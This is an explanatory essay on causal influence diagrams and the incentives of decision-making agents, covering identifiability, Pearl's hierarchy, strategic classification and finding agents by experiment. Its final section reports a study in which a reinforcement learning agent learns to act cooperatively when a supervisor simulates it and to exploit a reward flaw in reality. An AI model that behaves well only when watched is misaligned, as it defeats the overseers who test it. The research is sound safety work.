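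The reversed-arrow example extends to a longer chain. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) compares a chain X → Z → Y with the reversed chain Y → Z → X, where each variable is the exclusive or (⊕) of the previous one and a noise term. To turn this into a decision problem, suppose each variable differs from the previous one 10% of the time, the first variable in the chain is a fair coin, and the agent earns D + Y. Call the forward chain Model 5 and the reversed chain Model 5B. The two models have the same joint distribution under every policy. In Model 5, setting X to 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the value of control of X is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. In Model 5B it is 0. Unlike Models 4 and 4B, these two can be distinguished by setting X and observing Y.

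### Response incentives: what would have happened in the same case

In Model 6, X and e are fair coins. The agent observes O = X ⊕ e, chooses D, and earns 1 if D = O. In Model 6B, the agent observes O = e, and X affects nothing.

In both models, O is a fair coin that is independent of X. If somebody sets X, O is still a fair coin. If somebody sets O, X does not change and the agent reacts to the new value the same way in both models. Setting D, or several variables at once, also gives identical results, because the models share every rule except the one for O.

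The only optimal policy is to match O. Changing X always flips O, and therefore the decision, in Model 6 but never alters the decision in Model 6B, so X has a response incentive only in Model 6. If O follows Model 6's rule in some cases and Model 6B's rule in the rest, changing X in every case could alter any percentage of decisions between 0% and 100%, again with the same experimental results.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example with the same structure. A randomized trial shows that a treatment does not change the survival rate, and a particular patient took it and died. The trial's results are consistent with the treatment doing nothing, in which case the patient would have died anyway. They are also consistent with the treatment saving the half of patients who would die without it and killing the other half, in which case this patient would have lived without it.

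Such perfect cancellation is rare, which limits how much the example proves. Suppose e = 1 only 40% of the time. Setting X to 1 in Model 6 then gives O = 1 in 60% of cases, and setting X to 0 gives O = 1 in 40%. Matching O therefore produces D = 1 at rates of 60% and 40%, which is possible only if at least 20% of decisions respond to X. If an experiment changes how often each decision occurs under every optimal policy, there is a response incentive. Experiments generally can't prove that there is no response incentive while unrecorded noise still affects the decision, and they can't determine how many decisions respond.

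Shachter and Heckerman's canonical form specifies functions only for variables downstream of a decision. Everitt and colleagues therefore call it inadequate for defining response incentives, which concern variables upstream of the decision.

### Instrumental control incentives and the mediation formula

An instrumental control incentive compares actual utility with the utility that would follow if X took the value it would have had under another decision d. Let d* be the optimal decision. The average utility in the hypothetical situation is

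$$\mathbb E[\,\mathcal U_{X_d}]=\sum_x \mathbb E\big[\,\mathcal U_{d^*,x}\cdot \mathbb 1(X_d=x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal U_{d^*,x}$ is utility when somebody sets the decision to d* and X to x, while $X_d$ is the value X takes after decision d. No experiment shows both for the same case, because the agent cannot make two decisions at once. If the two quantities are independent, however, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

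$$\mathbb E[\,\mathcal U_{X_d}]=\sum_x \Pr(X=x\mid do(D=d))\;\mathbb E[\,\mathcal U\mid do(D=d^*,X=x)]$$

This is the mediation formula, and experiments can measure every term on its right-hand side. It computes what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, which Everitt and colleagues identify with the instrumental control incentive.

In the clicks example, two experiments are enough. In one, users see calm posts, and 20% become agitated. In the other, users see provocative posts while their agitation is set directly, and agitated users click 4 times while the rest click once. The formula gives 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, the same figure we got earlier from users' tempers. The result is the same whether the agitated 20% are touchy users or users who are agitated only by calm posts, although individual users react differently in those two populations.

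If the decision does not affect a variable that influences both X and utility, we apply the formula separately for each value of that variable and then average the results. This works because the variable has the same value in the actual and hypothetical situations.

The formula fails when the *decision* affects a variable that influences X and also influences utility by another route. In Model 7, a fair coin determines W = e, the variable X copies W, and

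$$U = D + \mathbb 1(X=W)$$

Model 7B is the same except that W = D ⊕ e. Under every policy, W is a fair coin independent of D in both models, and X equals W, so the joint distributions agree. Setting W makes X follow it in both models. Setting X leaves W a fair coin in both, so the two match half the time. No other experiment distinguishes the models either.

The optimal decision is D = 1, which earns 2. We now ask what would happen if X took the value it would have under D = 0.

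- In Model 7 the decision does not affect W, so X keeps its value and utility stays at 2. There is no instrumental control incentive on X.
- In Model 7B, X would be 0 ⊕ e, but the actual W is 1 ⊕ e. They never match, so utility drops to 1, and there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

The mediation formula gives 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5 for both models, which is wrong for both. It combines the values X takes when D = 0 with an unrelated value of W, but the definition uses the same coin toss for X and W.

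This structure is common in practice. A post may change how long a user stays on an app, and visit length may affect both how agitated the user becomes and how many items they click. In that case, experiments may not be enough to determine the incentive on agitation.

### The recanting witness and the two copies of the decision

W is what *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) calls a recanting witness. The paper studies how much of one variable's effect on another runs along a chosen set of paths. For an instrumental control incentive, these are the paths from the decision to utility through X. A recanting witness is a variable that the decision affects, with one route to utility inside the chosen set and another outside it. The name compares it to a witness who changes their story. In Model 7B, the route through X uses the value W would take if D were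 0, while the other route to utility uses the value W would take if D were 1.

Avin and colleagues prove that if there is a recanting witness, the results of all possible experiments are not enough to determine the effect along the chosen paths. Without a witness, they are enough if the noise terms are independent. To prove the first result, they construct two models with one input and one output. In both models, the output is 1 in two thirds of cases when the input is 0, and in one third when the input is 1. However, every case reacts to the input in one model, while only a third do in the other.

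For example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. We might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Experiments can't answer this question in general, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, which makes it a recanting witness. They can answer the same question about painkillers, because the headaches affect survival only by leading patients to take painkillers.

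The earlier picture of an agent with two copies of its decision, one of which acts only through X, works as long as each arrow out of the decision belongs to only one copy. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes this condition as each such arrow carrying a single value. The picture fails in Model 7B, where the arrow from D to W has to carry both copies' values because W influences utility both through X and directly.

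To build this hypothetical environment, we would have to split W into two variables, one for each copy of the decision. If the two versions of W share the coin e, utility is 1, as the definition requires. If each has its own coin, average utility is 1.5, as the formula predicts. An experimenter could give each version its own coin, but could make them share one only with access to e.

Experiments can sometimes determine the effect despite a recanting witness. Avin and colleagues note that this is true in linear models. It is also true if the witness W depends on the decision without any noise, since a single experiment then shows how W reacts in every case.

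The table collects the verdicts on X.

| Concept | Models | Same probabilities? | Same experiments? | Verdicts on X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information | 4: X = e; 4B: X = D ⊕ e | yes | yes | 0.5; undefined |
| Value of control | 5: X → Z → Y; 5B: Y → Z → X | yes | no | 0.32; 0 |
| Response incentive | 6: O = X ⊕ e; 6B: O = e | yes | yes | yes; no |
| Instrumental control incentive | 7: W = e; 7B: W = D ⊕ e | yes | yes | no; yes |

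### Three levels of causal knowledge

The ranking follows the hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues define its levels by the probabilities that each one can express.

1. Seeing covers ordinary probabilities, such as P(Y = y).
2. Doing adds probabilities under one intervention at a time, such as P(Yₓ = y), the probability that Y would be y if somebody set X to x.
3. Imagining adds joint probabilities for the same case under different interventions, such as P(Yₓ = y, Z_w = z).

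Value of information requires only seeing, apart from its proviso. Value of control belongs to doing because it compares expected utilities, which doesn't require knowing how the same case would turn out under two different rules. A response incentive compares D with Dₓ in the same case, and an instrumental control incentive combines $X_d$ with $\mathcal U_{d^*,x}$, so both belong to imagining. If there is no recanting witness, however, the mediation formula reduces the instrumental control incentive to doing.

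*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) addresses the general problem of sorting causal quantities into levels.

Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that the levels are distinct. A higher level *collapses* to a lower one for a given model if every model with the same recorded variables that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher one. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, the models with any collapse have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of having one. They conclude that to answer questions at one level, we generally need knowledge from that level or above.

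The proof changes a model without changing its lower levels. To separate interventions from observations, it typically makes all variables depend on a single hidden cause that reproduces the same joint distribution. To separate counterfactuals from interventions, it moves a little probability between settings of the noise. In one example, moving 0.5% of the probability away from each of two settings changes the share of patients who would survive both with and without high blood pressure, but all experiments still give the same results.

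*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how many extra bits it takes to specify the answers at a higher causal level given those at a lower one. Even for simple models with n yes-or-no variables, this number can grow with n².

We still need the pairs, because the theorem shows that something at the higher level remains open, but not whether a particular incentive does. With the biased coin in Model 6, experiments established that there was a response incentive but did not determine its extent. The theorem also covers models whose noise terms are dependent and does not assume that we know the causal diagram. If we know the diagram and the noise terms are independent, we can often calculate the results of interventions from ordinary probabilities.

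### Dawid's objection

If no experiment can distinguish Model 6 from Model 6B, they may not describe different situations. Bareinboim and colleagues cite a 2000 article by Philip Dawid as an example of skepticism about whether the third level is meaningful. His objection, applied to incentives, is that whether a response incentive exists can depend on a fact that nobody could check.

Richardson and Robins share part of this concern, although they use potential responses themselves. They object to assuming that noise terms are independent, which they consider untestable. The assumption also imposes a very large number of conditions that most purposes do not require, and it lets analysts calculate quantities that no randomized experiment on the recorded variables could measure.

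The mediation formula, for example, takes its inputs from experiments, but the step that multiplies them assumes that a case's reactions to different decisions are independent. Suppose there are two hidden, independent fair coins, e and f. If D = 0, then X = e and the agent earns 1 if X = f. If D = 1, then X = f and the agent earns 1 if X = e, plus a bonus of 1 for choosing D = 1. Under either decision, one coin determines X and the other determines whether X matches it. To anyone who records only D, X and utility, the winnings apart from the bonus therefore look like a coin toss unrelated to X.

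The optimal decision is D = 1, which earns 1.5 on average. The mediation formula also gives an average of 1.5 if X takes the value it would have had after D = 0, so there seems to be no instrumental control incentive. But that value of X is e, which always wins after D = 1, so the true average is 2 and there is an incentive. An analyst who recorded both coins would find the incentive, but nothing in the data on D, X and utility suggests that a variable is missing.

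There are several replies to the objection, and they differ in strength.

Bareinboim and colleagues argue that once we accept that a structural model can represent a domain, all three levels of the hierarchy exist, whether or not we know the model. Their argument answers the charge that counterfactuals are meaningless, but someone who shares Dawid's doubts need not accept its premise.

What counts as untestable depends on which variables we record. If the experimenter can observe e in Models 6 and 6B, they can tell the models apart by setting X to 1 in cases where e = 0. The observation O is then 1 in Model 6 and 0 in Model 6B. If unrecorded noise remains, the difficulty returns, but it is a practical limit on measurement and doesn't show that the question makes no sense.

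We may also know the mechanisms from the science of a field or from a system's design. Bareinboim and colleagues mention molecular biology and Newtonian physics as fields where this may be possible. Everitt and colleagues note that in AI systems, causal relationships often follow from the design of the agent and its objective. If O = X ⊕ e is a line of code, an engineer can read it, or run the program twice with the same random seed and a different X. Running it twice this way is an experiment on a single case, which is what a response incentive is about. But nobody can rerun the system's users with the same noise. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the deterministic relationships structural models require are often hard to determine in practice.

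Finally, people have reasons to ask about particular cases. A court deciding whether a treatment killed a patient needs to know about that patient, not the treatment's average effect. This is a reason to keep the concepts, but it doesn't let us check the conclusions we draw with them. An analyst who reports a response incentive in a case like Model 6 should therefore say which assumption about the mechanism the conclusion rests on.

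### Substitutes that need only experiments

Analysts who accept the objection can replace both concepts with versions that experiments can test. The simplest substitute for a response incentive requires that, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X changes the *probabilities* of the agent's decisions. Whenever this condition is met, there is also a response incentive in the original sense. But it is not met in Model 6, even though X changes every decision there.

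For instrumental control incentives there are more options, because researchers have looked for ways around the recanting witness.

One substitute for the value X would have had is a random draw. Keeping the decision at d*, we set X first to a random draw from the values it takes after d*, then to a draw from the values it takes after d, and compare average utility. If we compared the draw from d with actual utility instead, we would find an incentive even in Model 7, where the decision cannot affect X, because any random draw breaks the match between X and W. Average utility is 1.5 for both draws in both models, so we find no incentive in either, which is correct for Model 7 but misses the incentive in Model 7B.

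Another option is to measure only the decision's influence on X that does not go through W. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) divides a treatment's effect among four paths. The effects along two of them are generally not identifiable, because calculating them requires the witness to take two values at once. The path from treatment straight to mediator and on to the outcome avoids this problem. For incentives, we would let W and utility respond to d* and change only the part of X that depends directly on the decision. Under this measure, neither Model 7 nor Model 7B has an incentive, because X depends only on W. The measure also does not fully answer the objection, because the result for this path in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) still assumes independence between different counterfactual situations.

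*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) criticizes the standard definition of a path-specific effect because recording an additional variable can make the effect impossible to identify, even though more information ought to help. It instead defines the effect as the result of intervening on a path, and this effect can be calculated with or without a recanting witness.

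*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) turns the idea of two copies into an actual experiment. It defines mediation without nested potential responses, so that future randomized trials can test it. For a recommender, this could mean separating a post into its wording, which might affect only agitation, and its picture, which might affect only clicks. A trial could then combine provocative wording with a calm picture. The paper proves that its approach is closely related to nested counterfactuals when noise terms are independent, except where there is a recanting witness. In that case, the trial's designers must decide which part of the post affects W, and the answer depends on their choice. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, in *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, generalize this connection by matching different kinds of intervention to what weaker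 and stronger causal models can identify.

The last substitute comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose work Everitt and colleagues mention in their plain-language introduction to incentives. It tests whether the agent would choose a different action if its decision did not influence X. We fix X, let the agent choose a new policy, and compare its decisions before and after. This requires only the results of interventions.

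In Model 1, where a shop's reminders bring customers back, fixing X leaves the reminder with a cost and no benefit. The shop stops sending it, so the test finds an incentive, as the original definition does. The two give different results for the shop whose reminders annoy customers, where X = D and U = 2D − X. The reminder is worth sending whether or not it causes annoyance, so the test finds no incentive, while the original definition finds one. In Models 7 and 7B, the agent chooses D = 1 whatever the value of X, so the test finds no incentive in either.

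Everitt and colleagues note that this test leads to the same graphical condition as the instrumental control incentive. Both concepts therefore allow an incentive in the same diagrams, although their results can differ for a particular model.

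## How can we find out which causal diagram is right?

When two causal diagrams fit the same probabilities, an analyst can't tell from the probabilities alone which is right. The analyst has to get the causal facts from the system's design, from recorded data combined with some causal assumptions, or from experiments.

### What the builder knows

In Pair 1, a shop's reminder brings a customer back, and the shop earns money either from that visit (Model 1) or from an advertiser who pays for each reminder (Model 1B). Whoever wrote the code that computes the shop's reward can read it to find out which model is right.

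Knowing how the system was designed settles only part of Pair 2. The platform's engineers know whether they compute a user's profile label from the user's behavior or assign it at random. If they assign it at random, interest in sport doesn't cause the label, so the recommender has no response incentive on interest. But the code doesn't show whether the label then changes the user's interest. In Pair 3, the code doesn't help at all, because whether notifications make people click is a fact about people. The builder of an AI system typically knows what the system observes and what determines its reward, but much less about what happens in between.

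Even what the reward depends on can be unclear. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The model describes the user's opinions before any recommendation, so their diagram has no path from the recommended content through the user's changed opinions to the reward, and hence no instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

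In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out that this conclusion depends on where the model came from. Developers often train such models on past clicks. If people began to react differently to content, the new click data would produce different predictions, and the recommender would learn a different policy. It would then be adapting to how its content changes people, which the proposal was meant to prevent. The problem may not arise if the developers obtain the predictions in some other way, but the diagram would be the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an incentive analysis based on the diagram can be trusted only when no rule except the agent's policy depends on the other rules.

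### What recorded data can settle

If we know the causal diagram and the noise terms are independent, we can calculate the result of an intervention from data that nobody intervened to collect. For every course of events v in which X = x,

$$\Pr(v\mid do(X=x))=\prod_{V_i\neq X}\Pr(v_i\mid \mathbf{pa}_i)$$

and every other course of events has probability zero. This is the truncated factorization. It is the ordinary product of probability tables with the table for X left out.

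We can use a causal diagram without knowing every detail of it. Suppose we know only the causal order, a list in which no variable affects an earlier one. We can draw an arrow from each variable to every later one. The superfluous arrows do no harm, because once we know the values of a variable's true parents, the other earlier variables don't help us predict it. Probabilities are therefore enough if we know the causal order, have recorded all common causes, and have seen every combination of values. Each pair breaks one of these conditions.

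Pair 2 breaks the condition on order. Although the data fit both orders, the formula predicts that making everyone a sports fan would change the labels if interest comes first, but not if the label comes first.

Pair 3 breaks the condition on common causes. If the app doesn't record keenness, the formula counts the extra clicks as an effect of notifications, which is right for Model 3 and wrong for Model 3B. If the app did record keenness, the formula would average over it. For Model 3B, this gives the correct share of users who click a second time, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

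Pair 1 breaks the condition on combinations because the formula uses the average utility when a customer returns without a reminder, and this never happens. It does happen in the version where 5% of customers, at random, do the opposite of what the reminder predicts. Suppose the shop sends reminders to half its customers. In Model 1, those who return bring in 1.05 on average, since almost all of them had a reminder, which costs 1. The formula correctly gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 for making everyone return.

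Once the shop has learned that reminders are worthwhile and sends one to everybody, its records again contain no returns without a reminder, regardless of the 5% exceptions. So the records of an agent that already behaves optimally may be the least useful for working out its incentives.

Several conditions can fail together. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to the rest. For example, the youngest 40% of patients might recover under treatment 0 and the youngest 30% under treatment 1. The records would then show that 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recovered and none on treatment 0 did, even though giving everyone treatment 0 would cure more people than giving everyone treatment 1. Age is a hidden common cause of treatment and recovery, but recording it would not be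 enough to correct the comparison, because no younger patient ever received treatment 0.

Even when all the conditions hold, the formula gives only the results of interventions, so it can leave response incentives and some instrumental control incentives undetermined.

### When the order is unknown

We can sometimes infer an arrow's direction from data. In the earlier medical example, heart failure and the kidney disease are unrelated in the population but related among patients with swollen ankles. Only a collider produces this pattern, so both arrows must point to the swelling.

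But reversing the arrow between heart failure and an enlarged heart leaves all the independences unchanged, so we can't tell from them which one causes the other. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) cites Verma and Pearl's 1990 result that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only those whose two parents are not joined to each other.

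*Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) notes that even a perfect discovery method can recover a diagram only up to Markov equivalence, unless we assume more about its structure. The largest equivalence class for n variables contains n! graphs, each with every pair of variables joined.

The first recommender example is such a graph. Post, agitation and clicks are all connected to each other, which leaves 3! = 6 possible orders. The recommender chooses the post, so the post comes first, and two orders remain. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on agitation, worth 1.8 clicks, if agitation affects clicks, but not if clicks affect agitation. In this case, the analyst could check whether the agitation or the clicking came first.

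Discovery from independences also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from coincidence. Pair 1 violates this. In Model 1, the customer's return affects utility, but it never varies once we know whether the shop sent a reminder, so it looks irrelevant. The data fit both a graph where the reminder affects return and utility separately and a chain from reminder to return to utility, and these graphs are not Markov equivalent. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025) addresses cases like this, where the analyst has several candidate classes, and gives a sufficient condition for calculating an effect from all of them together with background knowledge.

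How much does it matter if we know only the class? Take the chain of variables X, Z and Y from Model 5, where neighbors differ 10% of the time and the agent earns D + Y. Three graphs fit the data:

| Graph | Value of control of X | Value of control of Z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X → Z → Y | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| X ← Z ← Y | 0 | 0 |
| X ← Z → Y | 0 | 0.40 |

An agent that can choose only D should pick D = 1 in all three graphs, so it loses nothing by not knowing which one is right. An agent that could also set one of the other variables has more to find out, but it can rule out setting X, because setting Z is at least as good in every graph. It only needs to compare setting Z with leaving everything alone.

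Park and Lee develop this idea for larger problems, including ones with hidden common causes. Their algorithm searches for the sets of variables that would be best to intervene on in at least one graph of the class. The agent tries only those sets to learn which one is best. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) observes that most methods for personalized decisions rely on a known causal structure, which many new applications lack.

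### Setting a variable in each pair

An experiment tells the two models apart in all three pairs. The table assumes that the recommender in Pair 2 matches the label.

| Pair | Experiment | Result in the first model | Result in the second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | make the customer return (X = 1) without a reminder (D = 0) | utility 2 | utility 0 |
| 2 | make every user a sports fan (Y = 1) | every label is 1; average utility 2 | half the labels are 1; average utility 1.5 |
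| 3 | switch notifications on (X = 1) and send the digest (D = 1) | average utility 1.9 | average utility 1.5 |

In Pair 1, an experiment on a single customer is enough to show which diagram is right. The same experiment also identifies the right member of the larger family, because the resulting utility equals a. However, the shop has to bring the customer back without changing anything else. A discount voucher, for example, would also lower what the customer pays.

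The experiment on interests in Pair 2 is hard to carry out because nobody can simply make a person like sport. The platform can instead change its own labels at random. Users' interests would then stay the same in Model 2 but follow the new labels in Model 2B.

Telling the models in Pair 3 apart takes more than one user, since some people click again in either model. Among 100 users chosen at random, about 90 would click a second time in Model 3 and about 50 in Model 3B. These counts would typically vary by three to five users by chance.

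If we don't have two candidates to choose between, we can test for each arrow separately. Kenton and colleagues describe a leave-one-out method. To find out whether W affects V, the experimenter fixes all the other variables, varies W, and draws an arrow from W to V if the distribution of V changes. With n yes-or-no variables, this takes up to n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ settings, which is 12 for three variables and 5,120 for ten. Kenton and colleagues mention that more efficient methods exist.

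They also state that the method always returns the correct graph, but in Model 6 it misses the arrow from X to the agent's observation, because changing X flips the observation every time without changing how often it is 1.

### Designing incentives means finding causes

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019), which Carey and colleagues cited, studies people who change their behavior because a classifier is judging them. Its running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn this may contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company has encouraged improvement, but if good engineers just happen to contribute more, it has encouraged what Miller and colleagues call gaming.

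The improvement from a classifier f is the average change in the quality Y that the company cares about:

$$I(f)=\mathbb E[\,Y \text{ after people adapt to } f\,]-\mathbb E[\,Y\,]$$

Suppose half of all applicants are skilled, half contribute, and the two match for 90% of applicants. The company starts rewarding contributors, and contributing takes little effort, so everybody contributes. The share of skilled applicants then rises from 50% to 90% if contributions cause skill, but stays at 50% if skill causes contributions. The company's data from before the reward are the same in both cases.

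Miller and colleagues turn this into a general result. They imagine a procedure that receives a joint distribution and the costs of changing each feature. It returns a classifier with positive improvement, or reports that none exists. They then use the procedure to find the direction of the arrow between two joined variables A and B:

1. Treat B as the quality to improve, and set the costs so that people can afford to change only A.
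2. Ask the procedure for a classifier that improves B.
3. If it returns one, the arrow runs from A to B. If it reports that there is none, the arrow runs from B to A.

If the arrow runs from B to A, changing A cannot change B, so no classifier can raise B by rewarding changes to A. If it runs from A to B, some change to A raises B, and a classifier can reward people for that change. The classifier also receives a copy of A's original value that people cannot alter, and uses it to compute each person's target. Asking for such a classifier once per arrow is enough to direct the whole graph. Since data alone generally do not reveal these directions, no procedure for finding such classifiers can work from data alone.

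The result assumes that the analyst already knows which variables are joined, that there are no hidden common causes, and that for every arrow, some change to the variable at its tail raises the *average* of the variable at its head. Miller and colleagues prove that the last assumption holds when each variable is a function of its parents plus noise, given faithfulness and some technical conditions. It fails if A changes how widely B varies but not B's average.

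They stress that these are not hardness results. A company can still run an experiment or use what it knows about its applicants, but it has to address the causal question.

Checking whether the classifier uses causal features isn't enough either. Suppose studying improves knowledge, knowledge improves test scores, and the classifier looks only at scores. If people can raise their scores with less total effort by studying, they will study, and their knowledge will improve. The outcome depends on how much effort each action takes as well as on the diagram.

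Miller and colleagues study what a classifier gives people an incentive to do, whereas the four incentives in the framework of Everitt and colleagues concern what the decision-maker itself has reason to observe or control. In their plain-language introduction, Everitt and colleagues listed extending the framework to other incentives as a question for future research. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) instead starts from a simple causal graph of the features and trains a classifier that accounts for changes both in people's features and in the outcomes those features cause.

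A similar argument does work for three of the four concepts, at least in simple cases. Suppose we want to find the direction of the arrow between A and B, and somebody can always tell us whether an incentive is present.

- **Value of control.** Let utility equal B. If the arrow runs from A to B, and some rule for A would raise the average of B, then A has value of control. If it runs from B to A, there is none.
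- **Response incentive.** Let an agent observe B and earn 1 for matching it. A change in A can alter the decision only if the arrow runs from A to B.
- **Instrumental control incentive.** This works when the decision affects both variables, as in the recommender example, where the incentive on agitation depended on whether agitation causes clicks or clicks cause agitation. The effects must not cancel out.

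Value of information can't be used in this way, because it comes out the same whichever direction the arrow has.

This strengthens the lesson of Pair 2. Anyone who could always judge these incentives correctly would also know which way the arrows run. But the argument doesn't cover Pair 3, which has a hidden common cause, or Pair 1, where we don't know which variables are joined.

### Finding the agent by experiment

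So far we have assumed we know which node is the decision and which is the utility. Kenton and colleagues propose to find this out by experiment as well, based on the idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

"Discovering Agents" illustrates this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time the mouse slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse will go left.

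The intervention here changes the rule for the cheese's location over many trials, and the mouse adapts its policy. This differs from the test for a response incentive, where the policy stays fixed. For each variable in the diagram, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism node*, which represents the rule that produces the variable, and look for dependences among these nodes. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's means that the mouse's policy depends on where the cheese tends to be.

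The mouse's policy also depends on how slippery the floor is, although the mouse presumably doesn't care about ice for its own sake. To check, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position matters to the mouse only as a means of getting cheese. If the experimenter instead cut off all the effects of finding cheese, the mouse would still adapt to changes in the rule for finding it, so finding cheese is the utility. The mouse's choice is a decision because its policy adapts but would stop adapting if the choice had no effects.

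To apply the test to Pair 1, suppose both shops learn that reminders no longer bring customers back. The shop in Model 1 stops sending them, because each one now costs 1 and earns nothing. The shop in Model 1B keeps sending them, because the advertiser still pays.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Among other things, agents must respond optimally to every change, break ties consistently, and each have their own utility. If a robot and a human share a goal, the method incorrectly identifies them as a single agent. The experimenter must also be able to replace the rule for any variable with any other rule, and the agents must know about the change. This is feasible in a software simulation, but not when the rule is how people form opinions.

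Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. A thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt if somebody converts the heater into a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

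The method can correct mistakes in a diagram that lead to wrong conclusions about incentives. In an actor-critic system, a critic scores the possible actions and an actor picks the one with the best score. Paul Christiano had questioned incentive analysis because of a seemingly reasonable diagram that treats only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, the system has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world or on its reward, although in practice it tries to influence both. The experiments show that the actor adapts too, so the correct diagram has two agents. The single-agent definition does not apply to the two-agent diagram, but a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent does give the expected incentives.

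The result still depends on which variables the analyst records. If the true utility is missing from the diagram, the method labels the utility's recorded parents as utilities. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the related objection that the same situation can be drawn with or without mechanism nodes, and the method finds an agent only when they are included. The paper instead scores a system by how well its behavior can be predicted by assuming it pursues a given utility. This score doesn't require an explicit causal model, but the analyst has to run different policies in the environment, so it can't be calculated from passive data.

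## When do these incentives predict what an agent does?

Once we have the correct diagram, we can see what an optimal agent would gain from knowing or controlling a variable. This is a fact about the agent's situation, but what a particular agent does also depends on the actions available to it, how it learned, and how it reasons about its own choices.

Suppose a separate program is trained on the reminder decision in each of the two shops of Pair 1. Each program tries sending and not sending reminders and keeps whichever earns more. In both models a reminder earns 1 and no reminder earns 0, so both programs learn to send reminders. With the same random seed, the two training runs would be identical because the programs receive the same numbers. But control over the customer's return X is worth 1 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 1B.

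The difference appears when the programs get another way to affect X. Suppose each shop can now phone customers for free, and a call always brings them back. In Model 1, calling without sending a reminder earns 2, so a program that keeps learning will switch to calls, but only after it has tried calling or worked out what a call would do. In Model 1B, a call earns nothing, so the program has no reason to stop sending reminders. The value of control therefore predicts what an agent will do once it has the new option and has learned its effects.

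### The structure that training optimizes

An agent can also learn a policy that is optimal for an environment other than its own. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. It focuses on cases where something alters the program's actions before they take effect, such as a supervisor stopping a robot. Langlois and Everitt use influence diagrams to describe the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimizes, and point out that this structure may differ from the environment's true one.

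They compared four algorithms. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, and updates these estimates as if the agent will next take the action with the highest estimate. Virtual Sarsa assumes the next action will be drawn from the agent's own policy, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually takes place. The last algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries variations of the whole policy and keeps those with the highest total reward.

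If nobody alters the actions, all four algorithms aim at the same optimal policies. To show how they differ, Langlois and Everitt built a small test. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent is in reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3.

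Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these rules.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

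In the true structure, the agent's policy affects what the supervisor does, so an optimal agent has reason to look cooperative in simulation. Only the evolution strategy learned to do this. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa behave as if exploiting in reality earned a reward of 3, although the supervisor stops them every time, because the structure they optimize doesn't include the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the supervisor's later interference, but not for the possibility that its current choice could prevent it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable here, even though they earn the least reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

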